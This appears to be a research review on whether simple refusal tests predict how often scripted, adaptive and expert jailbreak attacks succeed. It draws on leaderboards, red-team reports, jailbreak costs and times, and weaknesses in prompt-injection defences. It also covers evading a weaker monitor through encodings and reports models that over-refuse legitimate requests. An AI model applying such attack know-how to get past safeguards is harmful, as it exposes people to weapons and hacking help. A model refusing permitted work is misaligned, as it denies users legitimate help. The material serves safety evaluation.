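The hidden probabilities on plain requests only partly match the results when requests are disguised. Llama has the lowest value in both columns. Mistral has by far the highest value on plain requests, but the two Qwen models, which look almost as safe as Llama on those requests, are the most vulnerable to disguised ones. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.32, which is very weak evidence either way with only four models.

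Part of the mismatch may arise because the trees are only eight tokens deep. That is enough for a model to agree to help but rarely enough to give much help, so Mistral's 0.211 may mostly reflect a tendency to start by agreeing. If the values are averages over the 100 requests, they may also hide a few requests on which a model's safeguards are very weak.

The study also reports rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 between hidden probability and actual harmful answers. Each of the 540 data points for a model is one request in one disguise. The researchers measured the hidden probability on that disguised prompt and compared it with the share of 100 sampled answers to the same prompt that were harmful. The correlations therefore show that the tree is a reasonable shortcut for sampling a given prompt many times, but they don't show whether a plain request with a high hidden probability is more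 likely to produce harmful answers once disguised. Testing that would require comparing each request's hidden probability in plain form with its results under disguise, within each model.

The shortcut could still save testers time. Choosing the disguise with the highest hidden probability for each request produced harmful answers 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing one at random. But a tester has to try all 18 disguises on the model before making that choice, so the disguises must already exist.

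### When the attacker changes method

All these forecasts assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. If the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, the chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

and the early attempts may reveal nothing about the later values. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries with a method that works 0.1% of the time. The chance of success so far is about 10%, and continuing in the same way would raise it to 63% after 1,000 tries. If the attacker instead finds a method that works 20% of the time, ten more tries raise it to about 90%. Nothing in the first 100 results could have predicted this, because none of them used the second method.

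Even a small change in attack method can affect how many requests succeed. Hughes and colleagues compared 500 randomly altered versions of each request with 500 repetitions of the original wording on three models. The altered versions succeeded on 3.5 times as many requests for two of the models and 22 times as many for the third, so no single correction factor would convert one result into the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most resistant to the altered requests, but these ratios imply that a different model was the most resistant to plain repetition.

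The random changes needed far fewer tries when combined with a second technique. Used alone, and once per request, the second technique broke only 6.3% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination broke 74% of them in 274 tries, while the random changes alone needed about 6,000 tries to break as many. The curve that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the random changes alone gives only about 55% after 274 tries.

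An adaptive attacker may also change which model looks safer. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Llama was much less vulnerable to the 18 disguises than Qwen2.5 7B. But when an automated attacker could revise its prompts up to 12 times in response to the model, it succeeded in 57% of runs against Llama and 33% against Qwen. A second automated attacker succeeded in 57% and 20%, respectively. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each model attacked itself in the second test, and Llama may be better at writing attacks.

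Hidden probabilities were more useful when the researchers recalculated them for each new prompt the attacker tried. Using them to choose which prompts to develop further worked about as well as using a judge's scores, and the two methods found partly different failures. Against Llama, for example, at least one of the two methods succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 57% for the judge-guided attack alone. Some of that gain would be expected from running two attacks instead of one.

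Forecasting can still be possible when an attacker adapts. A tester can treat a complete run of an automated attacker as a single attempt, even if the attacker adapts many times within it. If every run starts with no memory of the others, the runs are independent, and the results of 100 can help forecast 1,000. Human experts, however, remember what worked, share it with colleagues and reuse it on the next request. After they find a universal jailbreak, most of the remaining requests may take only a few tries each. A forecast for experts would have to predict when they will find one, and repeated plain requests provide no data on that.

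## Do cheap scripted attacks predict expert attack better than simple requests do?

Cheap scripted attacks probably predict expert attack better than simple requests do, at least when some of the models are weak. The research group FAR.AI ran simple requests, random scripted attacks and expert-designed attacks on the same four models. The random attacks exposed a weak model that had looked as safe as a strong one on simple requests. However, the expert wrote every attack in advance, so the study did not test attackers who adapt. Other studies show that a defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still fail almost every time against adaptive ones.

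### Three kinds of test on the same goals

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The tests used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and half were less technical but more openly harmful.

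The researchers built the attacks from 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, and a program picked 1,000 of these combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same techniques, favouring those that tend to work in practice, but didn't tune them to any particular model. Some attacks included a follow-up message with fixed wording, but none changed in response to a reply. Both sets are therefore scripted attacks, and the second used expert skill only in its design.

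A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight goals per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 goals before running the remaining combinations on all 72. A combination with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first screen only about 3% of the time, so this step probably missed few universal jailbreaks.

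They also sent each model every goal as a plain request ten times and counted the goal as answered if at least one response was harmful.

| Model | Plain requests answered (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-designed (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

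Plain requests showed that Grok was the weakest model but not that Gemini was much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. The random combinations ranked all four models in the same order as the expert-designed ones. With four models and one tie, that agreement would occur by chance one time in 12, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive. The random search also took much more effort than the plain test, with 40,000 attempts on each model in its first screen alone, compared with 3,600 plain requests.

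The single harmful answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini may be false alarms. Three automated judges scored each response, and it counted as harmful only if all three flagged it. People checked 600 responses to jailbreak attempts and found that this method had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The false alarm rate on plain requests must have been far lower, or the judges would have flagged dozens of goals for each model. But one mistake in 3,600 responses would be enough to produce a score of 1.

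The random results predicted how the models would rank but not how often expert-designed attacks would succeed. The share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% for random combinations to 77% for expert-designed ones on Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. These are 12-fold and 26-fold increases, so a tester couldn't have used a single multiplier for both models.

This difference also makes it less reassuring when a random search finds no working attacks. If 0.1% of random combinations worked on a model, a search of 1,000 would find none about 37% of the time. If an expert's choices worked 26 times as often, about 13 of 500 would succeed. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed this harder test too, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

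### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each figure is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These figures imply that the whole search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, which a developer could afford to spend on every new model.

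An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimate the cost of finding and confirming the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works.

Their hypothetical attacker tries each combination eight times and continues to 103 attempts only if at least half of the first eight succeed. If a tenth of combinations pass this screen, the attacker averages about 18 attempts per combination instead of 103. The estimate is higher when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker has one weakness to find instead of several.

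For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the study gives only a lower bound of about $14,200 per universal jailbreak. Finding none in a search is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about three per search of that size, so the bound is the cost of the search divided by three. A search twice as long that also found nothing would roughly double the bound. The bound therefore depends on how much FAR.AI searched as well as on how strong the safeguards are. It is the same for both models, so the scripted test has its own floor effect and can't be used to rank them.

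The dollar figures depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement of the results, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at a cost of $24. But the estimated cost of a first jailbreak in cyber is $206, the highest of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. Grok was still the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini, under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. FAR.AI also cautions that the prices assume an attacker who has its tools, and that it deliberately left out some attacks.

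### Plain requests and weak domains

The table uses the same data to compare domains. It shows how many of the 72 plain requests each of the two weaker models answered, and the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak by random search.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, plain requests answered | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain requests answered | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
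| Chemical | 0 | $102 | 0 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 7 | $136 | 0 | $393 |
| Explosives | 4 | $164 | 1 | $316 |
| Cyber | 3 | $206 | 0 | $581 |
| Biological | 1 | over $14,200 | 0 | over $14,200 |

For Grok, the rank correlation between plain failures and weakness under random attack is exactly zero because of chemistry. Grok answered none of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its easiest domain to break. The other four domains rank in the same order on both measures. A developer who used plain requests to decide where to spend money on safeguards would have put those four in the right order but missed Grok's weakest domain.

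Across all ten combinations of model and domain, the correlation is 0.41. Gemini contributes little to this correlation because it answered only one plain request, so four of its five domains are tied at zero.

Whether a filter blocks plain requests may be more informative than whether the model answers them, though it isn't a dependable guide either. In biology, filters stopped at least 80% of plain requests to every model before it could respond, and random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any model. For Grok, filters stopped about 39% of plain chemical requests and almost none about explosives or cyberattacks. Fable 5's perfect score on plain requests came entirely from its filters. But OpenAI's filters stopped fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood every chemical attack in the study.

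Biology may also look safer than it is because the judges missed a third of the harmful biological answers in the human check. If they missed answers at that rate throughout, a combination that worked on every biological goal would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. But the same calculation gives 73% for explosives, also below the threshold, and the study did find universal jailbreaks there, so the misses can't have been spread so evenly. Expert-designed attacks had also produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so it was possible to reach the threshold in biology.

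### How much a correlation of 0.93 shows

Timm and colleagues also compared the average success rates of random and expert-designed attacks across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, and found a rank correlation of 0.93. They conclude that expert guidance strengthens attacks on weak points that random search already finds, but doesn't uncover different ones.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a cheap test can predict an expert-guided one. It also suggests that plain requests would have done worse. When *r*₁ is the correlation between A and B, and *r*₂ the correlation between B and C, the correlation between A and C must lie within

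*r*₁*r*₂ ± √[(1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)].

If the cost estimates put the ten pairs in the same order as the random attack success rates, success under random attack has a correlation of 0.41 with plain failures (*r*₁) and 0.93 with success under expert-designed attack (*r*₂). The correlation between plain failures and success under expert-designed attack could then be anywhere from about 0.04 to about 0.71.

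But the ten data points behind the 0.93 contain fewer than ten independent facts. By cost, biology is the best-guarded domain on both models, and Grok is weaker than Gemini in every other domain. Suppose both sets of attacks showed this pattern, which sorts the ten pairs into groups of two, four and four, and the order within each group was random. The expected sum of squared rank differences would be 1 + 10 + 10, or 21, and the expected correlation would be 1 − (6 × 21)/(10 × 99), or 0.87. Most of the agreement could therefore come from Grok being weaker than Gemini and both companies guarding biology well.

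The two sets of attacks also used the same techniques, goals and judges. The red-teamer had to spread the 500 combinations evenly over the collection's 23 main techniques, so expertise could only affect which other techniques went with them. The five techniques that the red-teamer favoured most, relative to random selection, had all raised success rates in the random search too, so a tester could have found them by analysing the random results, without an expert. This makes random search useful for improving attacks, but it also means that the study tested a narrow kind of expertise.

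One difference was that universal jailbreaks found at random usually worked in a single domain, while many of the expert-designed ones worked in three or more. An attacker can reuse a jailbreak that works in several domains, but a success rate calculated separately for each domain doesn't show this.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that use the model's responses to search for a weakness, because running them across so many goals would have taken too many resources. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The correlation doesn't show whether random search would predict the results of the omitted attacks, and it doesn't include either of the two models that withstood every fixed attack.

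### When attackers adapt to the defence

In several studies, tests with fixed attacks greatly underestimated how often adaptive attacks succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Ten of the defences mainly guard against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Adaptive attacks also succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against the other two, which are aimed at jailbreaks.

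Against two of the prompt injection defences, a standard set of fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the same kind of search reached 96%. The most resistant of the defences that screen inputs still let 71% of attacks through. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are "often among the easiest to break" with new attacks.

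These results show that a low score against fixed attacks doesn't imply a low score against adaptive ones. They are weaker evidence on whether both kinds of attack rank defences in the same order, because nearly all the defences scored close to zero against fixed attacks and close to 100% against adaptive ones, which leaves little variation to correlate. The defences also had no common test. The researchers followed each one's original procedure and added some benchmarks, so they caution that the scores aren't necessarily comparable between defences.

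Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 people collectively broke every defence they faced. On a selected group of cases, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human result therefore shows what a large group can do, not how often a typical expert would succeed.

An older study suggests that the order can change too. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B against experienced red-teamers. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three people made separate attempts of at most 30 minutes each. On the three defences tested both ways, people succeeded on 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than six automated attacks combined.

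The fourth defence, CYGNET, had a 0% attack success rate in its developers' own tests, but the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. CYGNET had seemed stronger than RR, another of the defences, under automated attack, but people broke it more often. The evidence for this reversal is weaker because CYGNET's automated figures came from a different set-up. The human attackers could also send several messages, while the automated attacks could send only one, and about 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one. Some of the gap between human and automated success rates may therefore reflect the length of the conversation rather than human skill.

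Defences that people broke less often didn't necessarily take them longer to break. Successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

More recent models show a similar change of order under automated attack. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) gave four models harmful questions from two public datasets with the same simple instruction. Three automated optimisers then revised the instruction based on the models' answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). The table shows the average score with the original instruction and with the most effective optimiser.

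| Model | Fixed instruction | Rank | Adaptive search | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 1 | 0.347 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 2 | 0.792 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 3 | 0.623 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 4 | 0.774 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the models' safety on the fixed questions and under this optimiser is 0.4. Qwen moved from second-safest to most dangerous, while Gemini had less room to get worse because it already gave dangerous answers to the fixed questions. The models ranked in much the same order under the other two optimisers, whose correlations with this one are 1 and 0.8. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but this suggests that a cheap adaptive attack may predict other adaptive attacks better than fixed questions do.

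The apparent conflict with FAR.AI's high correlation may arise because developers had prepared for some attacks and not others. Nasr and colleagues note that many developers build their defences using known attacks, then test those defences on similar attacks. FAR.AI adapted published techniques into new prompts because it expected companies to have blocked the originals. Like public lists of plain requests, scripted attacks probably lose predictive value once developers train against them. FAR.AI now proposes resistance to these attacks as a minimum standard for all leading models, which would give developers a reason to train against them.

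Failing a fixed attack remains strong evidence of weakness, because an expert can use the same attack. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Experts could hardly have succeeded more often, so further testing by them would have added little.

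Passing a scripted attack is harder to interpret than failing one. FAR.AI's random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four main models it tested. In the same month, Cisco's researchers obtained information on biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Their success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. Both findings can be correct, because an attack can succeed on some requests without working on the three quarters needed to count as universal.

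### Stronger attackers can change the result

The result of a test with expert attackers also depends on who the experts are. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by using language models as attackers. They removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models and tested them against 29 targets, making more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used methods modelled on human red-teaming and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

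The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable attackers succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to break. For most targets, success depended on the gap between the two:

log-odds of success = *k* × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) + *b*,

where the log-odds of a share *s* is log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). With the typical values they report, *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, a target that scores 60% on the exam would give way on about 10% of requests to an attacker that scores 40%. An attacker with the same score as the target would succeed on about 31%, and one that scores 80% on about 71%. The target is the same in all three cases.

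A model can therefore become easier to break after release, even if it doesn't change, because better attackers become available. Human experts, by contrast, may become less effective as models become more capable. Panfilov and colleagues assume a human red-teamer has an exam score of 89.8%. Their formula predicts success on about 91% of requests against a target that scores 60%, but only 11% against one that scores 95%. This forecast assumes that attack methods stay the same. Human experts also use what they discover on one request in later ones, which the automated attackers in the study didn't do, and they can use capable models as tools.

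Exam scores are only a rough guide to how well a model resists attack. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because their developers had trained them unusually heavily to refuse or to resist attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Developers can evidently make a model much more robust than expected from its general capability, so testers can't use exam scores as a substitute for attacking the model.

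Weak and strong attackers could also rank models' safety differently, unless greater skill raises success at the same rate against every model. For example, the log-odds of breaking model A might equal the attacker's skill minus 1, and the log-odds of breaking model B might equal three times the skill, minus 2. An attacker with a skill of 0 would then break A 27% of the time and B 12% of the time, while an attacker with a skill of 1 would break A 50% of the time and B 73% of the time. A tester who used only the weaker attacker would judge B safer, even though the stronger attacker breaks it more often.

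Skill varies widely even within one group of human attackers. In a public competition in November 2026, described on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people tried to break AI models, and only 1,179 of them succeeded even once. Of the 24 ranked models, the hardest to break gave way in 0.3% of attempts and the easiest in 11.4%.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, also uses attacks from its competitions to test new models. Leading models still score differently on these tests, though they would probably all score close to zero on plain requests. For biological misuse, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The three models ranked in the same order on the chemical test, at 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%. Comparing such scores with the same models' results in a later competition would show whether attacks collected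 from past experts predict how often new experts will succeed.

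## What do experts find in models that refuse almost every simple request?

Experts with enough time and access can usually get past a model's safeguards, though this takes anywhere from minutes to many hours. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. Several red teams that attacked newer models in 2026 found none, but they worked for limited hours and used their own definitions of success. Some of the largest differences in resistance to attack would have been hard to predict from scores on plain requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on difficult conversations modelled on ordinary use, but it resisted 81% of scripted attacks on the most severe biological topics, while its predecessor resisted 10%.

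### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems since late 2023. The universal jailbreaks it found worked on a range of harmful requests and produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Experts found such a jailbreak in every system, so the institute compares systems by how long an expert had to work to find one. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. Davies gives other comparisons from the same team's work.

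| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |
| One model, other harmful subjects against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |

The time experts need to break a model doesn't include work other people have already done. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new technique. If the developer had blocked the 10-minute attack, the time might have risen to hours with little other change to the safeguards. But Davies also says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. If the team got better in the months between the two tests, the 40-fold figure understates how much the defences improved.

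Luck also affects the comparison, because each figure seems to come from a single successful search. If an attacker has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, two equally strong systems would produce a gap of 40-fold or more in the observed direction about one time in 41. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true ratio could be from about 1 to about 1,600. With five independent searches on each system and the same observed ratio, the range would narrow to between about 11 and 150.

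The time an expert needs to develop an attack also doesn't measure danger directly. The institute cautions that a high compliance rate doesn't show that the information is correct or that a novice could use it. It expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice who obtains a finished jailbreak doesn't need the skill or time to develop one.

The institute doesn't name the two systems or give their scores on plain requests, so outsiders can't check whether those scores would have predicted the difference. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies.

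AISI's public results from 2026 add little about how long jailbreaks take. Its red team needed six hours to get hacking tips from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that spring, but this doesn't form a trend with the 7-hour biology result because the subjects differ. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers switched the cyber safeguards off, so they didn't measure how long it would take to get past them. The test does show what the models can do without those safeguards, since both solved the institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in.

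### Does robustness come from capability or from effort?

The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. It also tested whether smarter models resist attacks better, which is plausible because they may be better at detecting attempts to trick them. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in robustness, a correlation of about 0.31. Using the exam scores to predict robustness would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, because √(1 − 0.097) is about 0.95.

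A model's capability can even help an attacker. The institute gives the example of an attacker conversing with the model in a language or encoding that it understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

A weak correlation with capability doesn't by itself show that effort is the cause. The institute publishes no measure of effort, such as money or staff time, that others could compare with robustness. But it knows a good deal about what companies have done, because it has worked with several of them to find and fix attacks. The best public evidence that effort matters is the 30-fold difference between subjects within one model. Companies have built classifiers specifically for biology, which could explain the difference, while capability in general can't because the same model faced both attacks. Some of the difference may still come from the subject itself. The institute notes that subjects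 with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, since a company can block more requests without annoying legitimate users.

If effort is the main cause, a model's score on simple requests might predict expert results less well than knowing whether its company has trained it against adaptive attackers and which subjects its classifiers cover.

### What red teams reported in 2026

Developers' reports on recent models let us compare some results on direct requests with results under attack. OpenAI gives both for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, covers refusals but not jailbreaks in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). For Claude Fable 5, the table uses FAR.AI's plain requests and Anthropic's account of its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The direct tests differ too much between rows to rank the models.

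| Model | Result on direct requests | Who attacked | Time and access | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Answered 0 of 360, with filters on | Bug bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% or 99.53% harmless, depending on instructions, without extra safeguards | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, with safeguards on | No universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
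| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% safe on severe biology, without classifiers | Four private red-teaming organisations | Hours not given; testers saw which safeguard had blocked them | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | As above | OpenAI's own automated red-teaming | At least 200,000 GPU-hours in one part; access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits, since mitigated |
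| GPT-6.2 Astra, early version | 100% refused with safeguards; 2.1% with biology classifiers off | No jailbreak test by SecureBio | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The two attacks on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, had different outcomes. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's private reasoning and the policies its safeguards enforce, so they could see why an attempt had failed. The outside organisations learned only which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. If they started after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses its own testers found, they also faced a stronger system.

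An attack counted as a jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and left the model capable enough to do the task. For hacking, the testers checked capability with a set of exploit-writing problems. An attack that produced a few forbidden answers but made the model much worse at writing exploits would rate as less severe or not count at all. This is a sensible way to find the most dangerous attacks, but a finding of "no jailbreaks" doesn't mean the model gave no harmful answers.

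The 200,000 GPU-hours equal nearly 23 years of work by a single chip, and they cover only the computing used by the model under attack. We can't convert them into expert hours, because an automated attacker may waste most of its attempts on ideas that a skilled person would reject immediately. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to discover.

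### How much does a failed search show?

Like FAR.AI's cost figures for the models it couldn't break, the hours spent on an unsuccessful search give only a minimum. If the chance of success is constant from hour to hour and the average search takes *m* hours, then

chance of finding nothing in *T* hours = e^(−*T*/*m*).

If an average search on Fable 5.1 took 7 hours, about as long as the institute needed for its more resistant biology system, the chance of finding nothing in 74 hours would be about one in 39,000. Fable 5.1 was therefore probably a harder target for Trajectory Labs than that system was for the institute. But Trajectory Labs attempted hacking tasks rather than biology, and its attackers may have been more or less skilled than the institute's.

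If the average search took 74 hours, Trajectory Labs would have had a 37% chance of finding nothing. Its result rules out an average search time below about 25 hours at 95% confidence. The same calculation for the 1,000-hour bug bounty on Fable 5 rules out an average below about 330 hours. A well-funded criminal group could still spend 330 hours searching, which is about two months of full-time work for one person.

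These minimums are less reliable than the formula makes them look, because an expert's chance of success probably rises with experience of the target. Suppose a jailbreak takes one person 20 hours of sustained work to find. A hundred people working 10 hours each would not find it, despite spending 1,000 hours in total, but one person could find it in half a working week. Reports of failed searches would be much easier to interpret if they gave the number of people and the longest time any one person spent, as well as the total hours.

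The result also depends on the attackers' access. If feedback about which safeguard blocked an attempt let an attacker work three times as fast, 74 hours with feedback would equal 222 hours without it. OpenAI's four outside organisations had this feedback, so their failure is stronger evidence that the safeguards are hard to break, but nobody can calculate a minimum time for a successful attack without knowing how many hours they spent.

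In earlier tests, the institute broke every system whose safeguards it examined, although some took many hours. So when a team finds no jailbreak in a new model, one probably exists but would have taken longer to find.

### Would the plain-request scores have given warning?

OpenAI's biology figures allow the closest comparison. OpenAI measured refusals with prompts from ordinary use, red-teaming and synthetic data, so the set includes both plain and adversarial requests. It measured resistance to attack with the fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written. It ran both tests on the model without its classifiers.

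| Model | Severe biology prompts handled safely | Severe biology attacks resisted | 95% interval for attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 12.1% | 8.8% to 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 10.3% | 7.4% to 13.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 98.2% | 96.8% to 99.5% |

The refusal test ranked the three models in the same order as the attacks did, though two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The refusal scores did not show how large the gap under attack would be. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 94% safe answers but resisted few of the attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 5.5 points higher on safe answers and 88 points higher on attacks resisted.

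Some of the 88 points come from the choice of attacks, because the attacker models had practised on earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, so the new model wasn't just recognising attacks it had already seen.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model it released later in September, performed comparably to its GPT-5.6 counterpart on a benchmark of difficult conversations modelled on ordinary use. The benchmark concentrates on cases that earlier models handled badly, so scores should have had room to improve. Under scripted attack, however, GPT-6 Sol did better by 71 points on severe biology prompts and by 80 points on a broader set of high-risk biology prompts. It also did substantially better against adaptive, multi-turn attackers, which is some of the best evidence that the improvement extends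 beyond familiar prompts.

The benchmark of ordinary conversations covers many kinds of harm, such as extremism and sexual content, so a biology-only version might have shown more of a difference. Still, a developer who used the benchmark to decide whether the new model was more robust would have concluded that little had changed. OpenAI credits the GPT-6 generation's results to new training against attacks, which fits the institute's view that robustness depends on the effort developers put into it.

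A model can also resist more attacks because it refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-6 models, resisted 87.5% of the cyber attacks, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol, although Luna did worse on every other subject. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score under attack was a poor predictor of how well the finished product resists attack. The model alone resisted few of OpenAI's attacks, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak against the version with safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but acknowledges that these safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate users.

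Whether a model refuses almost every request also depends on who chooses the requests. On a separate list written by SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. Both models refused a much larger share of OpenAI's own severe biology prompts, even though they had no classifiers in that test and had safeguards switched on in SecureBio's. SecureBio may have included requests that OpenAI's policies allow, and it has noted that the answers it counts as failures vary in risk. GPT-6 Astra refused more than GPT-5.6 Sol on both lists.

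### A perfect score with one working layer

Testing a finished product with plain requests can miss a serious weakness, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio received several versions of the model three weeks before release and asked each for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every version with production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1%. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests in the same condition.

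In some cases, the early version replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considers this less risky but warns that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, even without the classifiers.

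With two layers of protection, the chance that a request gets a harmful answer is

chance that the classifier misses it × chance that the model then answers.

If an attacker's disguise gets past the classifier one time in 100, the attacker would succeed about once in 100 attempts against a model that refuses only 2.1% of what reaches it, and about once in 10,000 against a model that refuses 99%. Both systems would score close to 100% on plain harmful requests, because the classifier would block nearly all of them before they reached the model.

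An attack that fools the classifier may also fool the model, which would make the second factor larger than a plain-request test suggests. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so the two are less likely to share weaknesses.

SecureBio found the problem using undisguised requests, without jailbreaking. A simple test can therefore reveal what an expert would find behind the classifiers, provided that the developer lets testers switch each layer off. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by tightening their refusals of high-risk requests. Passing SecureBio's repeated test shows only that the updated model refuses those requests when they are undisguised, and an expert would disguise them.

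### When people disagree about whether a model broke

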